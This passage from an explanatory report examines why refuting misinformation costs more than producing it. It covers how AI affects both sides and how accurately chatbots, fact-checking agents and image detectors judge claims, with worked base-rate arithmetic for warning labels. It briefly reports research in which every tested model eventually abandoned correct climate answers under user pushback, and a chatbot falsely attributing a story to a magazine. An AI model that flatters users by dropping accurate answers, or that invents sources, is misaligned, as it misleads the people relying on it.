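Some of the delay is outside fact-checkers' control. After the 2024 knife attack in Southport, in northern England, false claims about the suspect's identity spread before verified information was available. British contempt of court rules, which protect the fairness of trials, can limit what the authorities disclose. When a car hit a crowd at a parade in Liverpool in May 2025, Merseyside Police published the suspect's nationality and ethnicity earlier than had been usual, and Full Fact cites analysis suggesting that this helped to contain false stories. In such cases, releasing information earlier can help more than hiring more fact-checkers.

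### Why refuting a falsehood costs more than making one

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy needed to produce it. He hadn't measured the ratio, but there are good reasons to expect that refuting takes more energy.

Somebody who invents a claim needs no evidence and can choose one that is hard to disprove. In May 2026, posts on social media suggested that a newly elected Reform UK councillor did not exist, and one of them had more than 380,000 views on X. Such a post takes seconds to write, but a fact-checker has to find evidence that the councillor is real and present it in a way that suspicious strangers will accept. In 2025, Full Fact also dealt with a fake Guardian-style article attributed to Yvette Cooper, then home secretary. Checking whether someone wrote an article can depend on official confirmation,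 which may not come quickly.

Fact-checkers also work to a standard that hoaxers can ignore. The code of the International Fact-Checking Network requires them to document their sources so that others can replicate the findings. A mistake damages their credibility, and even a correct verdict can expose them to lawsuits or harassment. In the network's survey in 2025, lawsuits affected 20% of organisations, and 65% faced harassment or threats. Someone posting falsehoods anonymously can make 50 attempts and needs only one to succeed.

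The gap varies from claim to claim. A reverse image search can expose a recycled photograph in a minute or two, which may be less time than the caption took to write. During the October 2025 by-election in Caerphilly, Wales, false claims about the result circulated while people were still voting, in a format that suggested they came from Google. Refuting them took almost no research, because nobody could know the result before the polls closed. It was harder to reach voters in the few hours when the correction still mattered.

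### What AI does to both costs

AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, perhaps mainly by helping people vary a message, produce it in several media and work in unfamiliar languages. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which examines Taiwan and India, argues that these gains were larger than any gain in realism, because people could often make realistic fakes with older editing methods. In India, where labour was cheap, operators still paid people to post material but used AI to make each version slightly different, so that neither readers nor software would recognise it. This makes claim matching harder, since the software has to recognise that a reworded post repeats a claim somebody has already checked.

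AI-written text was spreading quickly even before most of today's tools existed. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) cites Hanley and Durumeric's finding that synthetic articles increased by 474% on disinformation sites and by 57% on mainstream sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Percentage growth can be large when the starting number is small, and synthetic articles are not necessarily false. Still, the difference between the two groups suggests that disinformation sites adopted the technology faster.

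Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that staff suspected AI was involved in the material behind four of the checks they published in November 2024 and at least 27 of those published in October 2025. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked in October 2026.

It is less clear whether the share kept rising after October 2025. Full Fact published about 62 pieces in an average month of 2025, and 27 out of 62 would be well over a quarter. But the two figures may not be comparable, because one counts checks in which staff suspected any use of AI and the other counts AI-generated false content. Full Fact calls the earlier comparison anecdotal. Fact-checkers also choose what to write about, so neither figure measures how much of what people see online is AI-generated,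 though both show that fakes take up a good deal of the charity's time. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, half the organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, and another 42% called them a moderate one.

Checking has also become easier. Only 5% of the surveyed organisations used no AI in 2025, compared with 20% the year before. Most used it for research, and more than half for translation. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries have used Full Fact's tools. Caulfield ran 82 posts through his agent overnight, more than a third of the number of verdicts Full Fact reached in an entire election campaign. The comparison favours the agent, because Full Fact's staff also had to find the claims and stand behind every published verdict, but it suggests that a first check now takes much less work.

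It is unclear whether AI helps people who spread false claims more than it helps fact-checkers. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a growing mismatch between sophisticated attacks and existing defences. That is a judgement about published methods, not a measurement of what either side spends. The answer probably depends on the claim. If the evidence is already online, an AI agent can find it in minutes, and the old gap between the speed of lying and the speed of checking may largely close. If the evidence is in a police file or a witness's memory, AI makes the lie easier to produce but does little to speed up the refutation.

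### Do most posts need a check?

One could object that comparing the number of posts with the number of checks exaggerates the problem. Claims repeat, a small number of posts get most of the attention, and many fakes do no harm, so fact-checkers may only need to cover the few claims that matter.

Repetition makes the task smaller. The 135 narratives in the midterms study accounted for more than 1.8 million posts, an average of over 13,000 each. The 164 fact-checks could have covered every narrative once, but they covered fewer than half, partly because fact-checking organisations compete for readers and often write about the same stories. Better coordination would have helped even without more staff. It would not have been a complete solution, because some claims take longer to check than others. A fact-checker who can debunk a voting statistic in an afternoon might need a week for a claim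 about voter suppression. The researchers also excluded narratives that hardly spread, so the full number of false claims was higher.

Fact-checkers can also reuse a published check when the claim returns. Full Fact calls the most persistent claims "zombie" claims. They include false stories about MPs' breakfast expenses and confusion over whether the health service's waiting list counts people or cases. Reusing a check saves research, but the claims keep coming back.

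The best evidence on harmless fakes comes from a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. The researchers assessed each piece with a model of how false information can cause harm, directly or by adding to the effect of similar claims. They judged that 46 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as violent unrest, financial loss through scams, or damage to people's health, and that the other 66, or 59%, had little or no such potential.

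The 59% figure cannot be applied to AI fakes in general, because the 112 pieces are not a random sample. Full Fact describes them as a snapshot. Together they had been seen tens of millions of times, whereas a typical AI fake probably reaches very few people. If the selection favoured prominent or worrying examples, the harmless share among all AI fakes would be higher than 59%, but it cannot be calculated from this collection. The ratings are also a model's judgement of potential harm, and the researchers did not measure what happened to people who saw the material. Even so, the result supports the idea that fact-checkers can safely ignore a lot of false content, although they still have to spend time looking at an item before deciding to ignore it.

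Fact-checkers can spend time on harmless falsehoods while true stories that do damage go unchecked. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied 13,206 links about Covid-19 vaccines that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of the American vaccine rollout in 2021, in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They treated a link's total effect as its effect on each viewer multiplied by the number of viewers.

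To estimate the effect per person, the researchers showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how the headlines changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers used ratings from other participants and machine learning to extend the results to the remaining links, then combined these estimates with Facebook's viewing figures.

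MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that stories fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion Facebook views. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about the vaccine reached so many more people that their estimated total effect was 46 times greater. The most-viewed link was an article from a well-regarded mainstream outlet about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. The headline implied that the vaccine was to blame, although the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

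Fact-checking may have caused part of the 46-fold difference by working as intended, because Facebook reduces the reach of posts that fact-checkers rate false. The unflagged content also includes any false stories that fact-checkers had not reached. The estimate concerns people's intentions rather than actual vaccinations, and it covers one subject in one country. An exploratory calculation by the researchers suggested that up to three million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the unflagged content, but that requires a further assumption about how intentions turn into behaviour.

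Even with those reservations, the study weakens the idea that fact-checkers could cope by concentrating on a few serious falsehoods. Attention was concentrated, but much of it went to material that a verdict of "false" would not fit. The doctor had died, and reporting the death was legitimate, but readers lacked the context that the cause was uncertain and such deaths were rare. Full Fact has a similar problem in its political work, where misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication. In April 2026 its staff found more than 50 local election leaflets containing a chart or graphic. At least 14 had no reliable evidence for a specific claim about how local people would vote, or were unsourced or misleading in some other way. Some used real national polling figures as if they applied to the local area.

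Allen recommends that platforms prioritise reviewing the people and organisations with the largest followings. This would use limited staff better than checking whatever is easiest to disprove, as fact-checkers seem to have done in 2022. Reviewers would also have to act early, because by the time a story's viewing figures show that it is important, many of its readers have already seen it.

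## Automated checking and how often it is right

Readers rarely check posts, and professional fact-checkers can cover only a small share of them, so software has to check the rest. An automated check takes seconds or minutes and costs little, so the main concern is now how often the result is right, rather than the volume of posts. Published accuracy rates vary widely, largely because the tests involve very different tasks.

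### How an automated check works

Most systems work in the same order as a human fact-checker. They pick out a checkable claim, look for an earlier fact-check of it, gather evidence if they find none, choose a verdict and write an explanation. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) describe such a system, which they built from small language models that anyone can download.

One item used to test ClaimCheck was a speaker's attack on Donald Trump. The speaker alleged that Trump calls climate change a hoax, suggested detonating a nuclear bomb over the Atlantic because of hurricanes, and thought the biggest problem in the Revolutionary War was a shortage of airports. ClaimCheck split this into three questions and searched for an answer to each. A system that overlooks one of the three gives a verdict on only part of the remark. Implicit claims, such as that a clip shows a real ship,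 are even easier to overlook. Most accuracy tests start from claims that fact-checkers have already written out, so their scores don't count these errors.

Someone also has to decide which posts the system should check, and on X, users' questions can help. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, runs a public dashboard of the posts that users most often ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, to fact-check. Its staff consider a large number of such requests a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim.

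The next step is claim matching. ClaimCheck searches Google for the claim, keeps articles from 17 fact-checking and news sites, and uses a language model to filter out irrelevant ones. This raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 62.6% on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The gain is small partly because the researchers excluded every fact-check published after the date of the claim, so only claims that had circulated before could match. Matching that is too loose puts an old verdict on a post that says something different. Meta generally leaves reworded posts alone for this reason, but matching that is too strict misses posts that repeat a claim with a few words changed.

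For a new claim, the software writes search queries, opens the top results and looks for answers. This fails when the evidence is not online, the useful page is in another language, or most of the results repeat the claim, as they did for people who searched for "engineered famine". Retrieval seems to cause more errors than any other step. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) cites accuracies of 54.2% to 72.8% for systems that find their own evidence, and more than 81.6% for systems that receive evidence gathered by people.

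Even with good evidence, almost one verdict in five can be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right AVeriTeC verdict 53.2% of the time from memory alone, but only 39.6% of the time when Putta and colleagues gave it the evidence ClaimCheck had found. Incomplete evidence may have made it more likely to choose "not enough evidence" on claims it could have judged from memory. A much smaller model reached 62.6% with the same evidence after the researchers trained it on other AVeriTeC claims. Some of that improvement probably came from learning how these fact-checkers use their four verdicts, which would not carry over to an organisation with a different rating scale.

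A model can also abandon a correct verdict when a user disputes it in conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model eventually did this with accurate answers about the climate.

Finally, the software writes an explanation, which may include claims that are not in its sources. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests whether models can summarise a document without adding unsupported claims. On 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models are not reliably better at this. Even when the verdict is correct, an invented detail gives anyone who dislikes the verdict a reason to dismiss it.

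Small failure rates accumulate over the five steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, and the check failed whenever any step failed, it would succeed only about 77% of the time.

### What detectors, watermarks and signed files can show

Checking pictures and video requires extra tools, such as AI detectors. An AI detector is a model trained to tell generated images from photographs, usually by faint traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. It returns a score, such as the 81.1% that one detector gave the sinking ship clip. The score measures how closely the clip resembles the generated material in the detector's training data, so it does not mean that 81 of every 100 such clips are fake. A new generator, or the compression that a platform applies to uploads, can change that resemblance.

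*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the kind of image that fact-checkers meet. It used 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten specialised detectors scored below their own average on eight earlier benchmarks, as measured by balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on fakes and on genuine pictures). For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. A checker who took a majority vote of the detectors would therefore have accepted more than a third of the fakes.

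Most detectors missed small, local edits to a photograph even when they had correctly judged the original to be real, so they offer little help with the "hybrid" images that worry van Ess. Cropping a picture made most specialised detectors better at finding fakes but most general-purpose AI models worse, so two people checking the same picture can get different answers if one of them has cropped it.

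Detectors also mistake some genuine photographs for fakes, and *Déjà VAE* (2026) points out that a false accusation can harm a real person. Its researchers found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform on images in circulation. They also warned the makers of one benchmark, Chameleon, about a "metadata shortcut", meaning that information in the files could reveal the answer without any analysis of the picture. A high score in a company's own tests is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on a screenshot of a repost.

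A watermark such as SynthID gives firmer evidence because the generator adds it on purpose. A positive result is strong evidence that somebody used AI on the picture, although, as with the Kennedy image, it does not show which part. A negative result shows very little, because the picture may come from a generator that does not use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark.

Signed provenance data records where a file came from and how it was made or changed. A camera or editing program attaches this record to the file and seals it with a cryptographic signature. Anyone can then use the signer's public key to confirm that neither the record nor the file has changed since. The best-known standard is C2PA, whose records appear to users under the name Content Credentials.

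A valid signature shows who or what signed the file and what history was recorded for it. It cannot show that the caption is true, because a camera will also sign a picture of a staged scene or of a screen. Many genuine pictures have no record because most cameras in use do not create one, screenshots do not preserve it, and platforms often remove it when people upload files. Treating unsigned pictures as suspect would therefore cast doubt on most of the real photographs online.

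### Tests against fact-checkers' verdicts

The largest test on text compares AI models with PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the newest version was from March 2025.

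PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and, for the most ridiculous falsehoods, Pants on Fire. Each model had to choose the same rating as PolitiFact or answer that it lacked enough information. The researchers scored them with a measure called macro F1, which starts from precision and recall. For the rating False, precision is the share of the claims a model rated False that PolitiFact also rated False. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's False claims that the model rated False. F1 combines the two:

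F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose PolitiFact rated 120 claims False, and a model rated 100 claims False, matching PolitiFact on 60 of them. For the False rating, the model's precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common.

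Without web search, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so the weakest did no better than guessing. Versions that reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. These scores make the models look worse than they would to an ordinary user, because choosing False instead of Pants on Fire counts as an error, just as choosing False instead of True does. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 reached nearly 70% on PolitiFact claims when the researchers reduced the ratings to true and false. The more cautious models probably also lost some recall by admitting that they lacked information.

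Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers, so it may hardly have used its search results.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the biggest gains came from curated evidence. The researchers summarised nearly all of PolitiFact's articles, stored the summaries in a database and gave each model the ones most similar to the claim. Macro F1 more than tripled on average, rising by 233%, and the best combination went from 0.27 to 0.90.

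That result mainly measures how well models match claims to existing fact-checks. The database included PolitiFact's article on each tested claim, and that article's summary was among the six supplied 98% of the time. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model had to recognise the matching summary and copy its rating. Claim matching is worth doing well because falsehoods keep returning, but the result shows almost nothing about how models handle claims that nobody has checked. The GPT-4o search result has a milder version of the same problem, since 46% of the answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

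DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. The AVeriTeC figures support the claim about access better than DeVerna and colleagues' own experiment does, because people gathered AVeriTeC's evidence without attaching a verdict. The figures also show that reasoning still causes some errors.

Chen and colleagues report more recent results on 491 AVeriTeC claims. They turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers into instructions that an AI agent could consult while it worked. Their best system, which used the 31 July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched the fact-checkers' verdict 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% without the instructions. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, improved from 69.4% to 74.2%. With the instructions, it did about as well as the DeepSeek model, which is two years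 newer, did without them. Most of the benefit came from using the instructions during the search for evidence.

The same system's macro F1 was only 0.48. Macro F1 gives each type of verdict equal weight, however few claims fall under it, so a score this far below the system's accuracy means that it did well on common verdicts and badly on rare ones. AVeriTeC's less common verdicts are "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", so the system is probably weakest on unproven claims and on posts that mislead by selecting true facts, which are also the posts that a simple label fits worst.

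### Chatbots and the day's news

Claims from a fact-checker's archive are always old, but Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on the day's news. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, they asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in newly published BBC articles in six languages. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. With web search turned off, the scores fell to between 51% and 61%.

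Each question came with five possible answers, which someone checking a doubtful post wouldn't have. When the researchers removed these options in a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points. BBC stories are also easy to find online, so stories from smaller outlets would probably produce more errors.

More than 70% of the wrong answers came from retrieval errors. The chatbot either found nothing relevant or relied on a page about the same subject with different facts. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by members of the research team, gives the example of a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12% and answered 10%. Accuracy in Hindi averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages.

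The part of the audit closest to fact-checking used questions that each contained one false detail. Someone who has just read a false post is likely to ask this kind of question. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the false detail most often, in 80% of questions, while Grok 4 flagged it in 59%.

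The company Forum AI used a different method and found many more errors. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of 12,542 chatbot answers on news and current affairs contained at least one factual error. The company's ranking of the chatbots is close to the reverse of the Stanford ranking.

| Chatbot | Same-day questions answered correctly, February 2026 (Suzgun and colleagues) | Answers without a factual error, published May 2026 (Forum AI) |
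|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85% (GPT-5) | 91% |
| Gemini | 94% (3 Pro), 96% (3 Flash) | 75% |
| Claude | 90% (4.5 Sonnet) | 59% |
| Grok | 95% (Grok 4) | 57% |

A long answer contains many statements, and Forum AI's test fails it for a single wrong date, whereas a multiple-choice answer can fail in only one way. The companies may also have updated their chatbots between the two tests. Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its experts 86% of the time, so some of the errors it counted may not be errors. Neither column measures a chatbot's general accuracy.

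NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test closer to what a worried reader would do. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

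The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Meta AI did worse with an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and its answer cast doubt on the story only in the sixth paragraph.

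NPR's comparison with ordinary search is more useful than the score, since a reader without a chatbot would probably use a search engine. The chatbots left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did so more often, although Google's were much better than Bing's. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

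The main weakness of the NPR test is that all 15 stories were false. A chatbot that called everything false would have scored perfectly, so the test cannot measure how often a chatbot rejects true stories.

The least favourable evidence on automated checking comes from Full Fact. In February 2026 its staff began asking chatbots about claims they were checking, just before publishing their own articles. They used Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Over five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before the relevant fact-check came out. Of those 33, 27 concerned pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro misclassified real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

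In several cases, the chatbots found Full Fact's article after it was published and improved their answers, but in others they did not. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor.

These errors show what can go wrong, but not how often, because Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. A model that could not open a link may never have seen the image. Google called the models out of date, which fits the two 2.5 versions better than 3.1 Pro, part of its latest generation when Full Fact reported. Google also said that when it repeated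 the test, Gemini debunked the same claims. By then Full Fact's articles were online, so the repeat mostly tested whether Gemini could find them.

Full Fact has since started a more systematic benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Some gave outdated facts as current, or applied a rule from one part of the UK to the whole country. One model stopped giving a previously coherent answer, a kind of error that a test on a single day would miss.

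### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many people on X already use a chatbot to check facts. A user can tag Grok in a reply and ask whether a post is true, and Grok answers publicly, usually within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service that answered on X. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two.

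*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that its replies typically reached small audiences. About 77% of the users in the sample had called on Grok only once. Grok therefore works more like a private answer to a curious reader than like a warning label, which is shown to everyone who sees the post.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, examined requests for Grok to check posts in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. If Grok was roughly right, people question accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. A checker therefore has to be good at confirming true claims as well as exposing false ones, but the NPR test measured only how well checkers expose false claims.

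Grok's accuracy is not fully known. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same claims, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding claims the Perplexity model could not resolve. This is weak evidence of accuracy because two models that read the same websites can make the same mistakes.

Human fact-checkers provide a better comparison. Wack and Warren cite a result from Renault and colleagues, who hired three professionals to rate 188 posts. Grok 3, the version from early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). But such low agreement among professionals suggests that the posts were difficult or the rating categories unclear, so matching it is not a demanding standard. Comparing Grok only with verdicts on which all three agreed would be more informative.

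Grok's answers are also hard to verify. Only 30% of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence.

Breaking news has been a weak point for Grok for some time. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described the problem in June 2025, when recycled footage and AI-generated scenes of strikes were circulating together. Full Fact found similar errors with Grok 4 in 2026, including a fire in Glasgow that Grok identified as a missile strike on Tel Aviv. Indicator strongly advises against relying on a single Grok answer about fast-moving news or pictures of conflict, but accepts that Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts. Grok can be right about most posts and still be unreliable on conflict images, because about 90% of the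 requests that Wack and Warren studied concerned the facts in a post and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic.

### Caulfield's 82 photographs

Caulfield is far more optimistic than most of these tests justify. In his November 2026 article, he declares that manual fact-checking is over. He expects the profession to survive, but predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise an AI system that checks claims in batches.

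Caulfield's evidence is the agent that checked 82 photographs from X overnight. He spent about a month building it, drawing on eight years' experience with automated checkers, and adjusted it using a couple of hundred other examples. Some of the photographs were genuine and others fake, and only some had accurate captions. Many of the checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or a similar picture, which Caulfield regards as normal because professionals also spend much of their time finding earlier work. He judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

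There are good reasons to take the agent seriously. It is newer than nearly everything in the published tests, and it follows a procedure instead of answering a single question. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a good procedure can matter as much as a better model. The agent also links to sources for its findings, so a person can retrace its steps, which is impossible with most of Grok's answers. It can also succeed when one tool fails. Although it could not read SynthID watermarks, it used the game cases on the shelf to identify the supposed childhood picture of Bieber and Gomez as a fabrication.

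Caulfield gives no error rate for the agent. He read all 82 checks and published a few that impressed him, which shows what the agent can do at its best but not how often it is wrong. He writes that the output "requires human validation". A fair test would have fact-checkers judge the same photographs without seeing the agent's findings, then count the disagreements and work out who was right. Even if the 82 photographs were a random sample and every check was correct, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

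Validation also limits how much the agent can do. If a person needs ten minutes to confirm each check, reviewing the 82 checks the agent finished overnight takes nearly 14 hours. That is still a large saving if each check would otherwise have taken several hours. But the number of finished checks depends on how many people are available to review them, unless someone decides to publish the agent's verdicts without review.

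## False alarms and when a probability justifies a warning

When a platform publishes an AI agent's verdicts without review, some of them will be wrong. The agent can miss a false post, leaving it without a warning, or raise a false alarm by putting a warning on a post that doesn't deserve one. The number of false alarms depends on both how accurate the agent is and how many of the posts it checks are false.

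### Why an accurate checker can give mostly wrong warnings

Suppose a platform runs a checker on a million posts, of which 2% are false (the base rate). The checker catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | False posts | Sound posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| No warning | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

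Only 18,000 of the 67,000 warnings are correct, so the checker's precision is about 27%. Yet it classifies 94.9% of all posts correctly. A checker that never issued a warning would classify 98% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker when most posts are sound.

Catching all 20,000 falsehoods would raise the checker's precision to only 29%. To reach 90% precision while catching the same 18,000, it would have to raise no more than 2,000 false alarms among the 980,000 sound posts. This would mean cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

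The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is:

precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data. They used a program that identified official economic announcements from sudden price jumps, and checked its detections against the official calendar. On dates when the US Federal Reserve had scheduled an announcement, every detection was real. On the first Friday of each month, when 82% of dates had an announcement, 9% of detections were false. On a broader set of working days, when only about one in ten had an announcement, 82% of detections were false. Averaging the program's precision on the first two sets of dates would have predicted about 95% precision on the third, but the actual figure was 18%.

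Tests of fact-checking software can mislead in the same way, because they often contain about as many false items as true ones. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that scores texts for features common in misinformation, such as emotional language and missing references. On short texts, 41 of the 50 items it flagged were false, a precision of 82%. If only 2% of items were false, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 7%. Spitale and Germani intend the tool for use under human supervision, which it would certainly need at that precision.

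A base rate of 2% is plausible for an ordinary feed, but the rate varies with the platform and with how posts are selected. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026), fact-checkers rated nearly 12,000 posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Misinformation made up 1.3% of relevant posts on LinkedIn, the only platform that supplied random samples, and 20.1% on TikTok. The TikTok posts came from keyword searches, and about half the keywords were ambiguous or associated with misinformation, which probably explains part of the difference. Including irrelevant posts, such as those about sport and recipes, lowered the figures to 0.7% and 11.2%.

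Software can achieve a very low false-alarm rate on a narrow task. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) used an AI agent to find election rumours on the social network Truth Social, where they made up 0.66% of posts. People reviewed 250 posts that the agent had labelled as rumours and rejected 10.8% of them, which gives a precision of about 89%. If the agent labelled 0.66% of all posts, it wrongly flagged about 0.07% of them. But the agent only had to find specific claims about one election that contradicted facts documented by a government agency, which is much easier than judging any claim on any subject.

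When falsehoods are rare, a checker that misses many of them can still be the best choice. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared language models that flag harmful content. That task differs from finding false claims, but the arithmetic is the same. One model missed 54% of harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless ones. It had the lowest weighted error total when no more than 5% of the content was harmful, although models that missed less did better when Hu gave each miss much more weight.

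### Checking only the posts that people have flagged

A platform can avoid much of this problem by checking only posts that many users have flagged. Such posts are more likely to be false, so the base rate is higher. The checker in the example would have a precision of 67% at a base rate of 10%, and 95% at a base rate of 50%. A base rate of 50% is plausible. In Wack and Warren's sample of posts that users had asked about, Grok judged nearly half to be false.

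This is a good reply, but checking only flagged posts lowers recall. Suppose users flag 30,000 of the million posts, and 12,000 of those are false. The checker would catch 10,800 falsehoods and produce 900 false alarms, a precision of 92%. But it would never examine the other 8,000 false posts, so it would catch only 54% of all falsehoods instead of 90%. Many people may also see a post before anyone flags it.

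The false-alarm rate may also rise. Sound posts that people flag are likely to be surprising, satirical or politically unwelcome, and these are probably harder for software to judge than holiday pictures. If the software wrongly warned about 15% of them instead of 5%, precision would fall to 80%. Opponents could also organise to flag sound posts, which would add more of them to the queue.

Another option is to run a second check on everything the first one flags. Among the 67,000 warnings in the example, 27% are correct, so the second checker starts from a much higher base rate. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 16,200 of the correct warnings and 2,450 of the false alarms, so 87% of the confirmed warnings would be correct. In practice, checkers often make the same mistakes, as Yu and colleagues found with image detectors.

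### How likely a falsehood has to be

A precision of 27% is clearly too low for some warnings, but it may be good enough for others. Let *p* be the probability that a post is false, *B* the benefit of warning on a false post and *C* the cost of warning on a sound one, both compared with doing nothing. A warning brings the benefit with probability *p* and the cost with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is:

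*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when *p*(*B* + *C*) is greater than *C*. The platform should therefore warn when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a correct warning does as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold for warning is a probability of 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if the good is nine times the harm, and rises to 90% if the harm is nine times the good.

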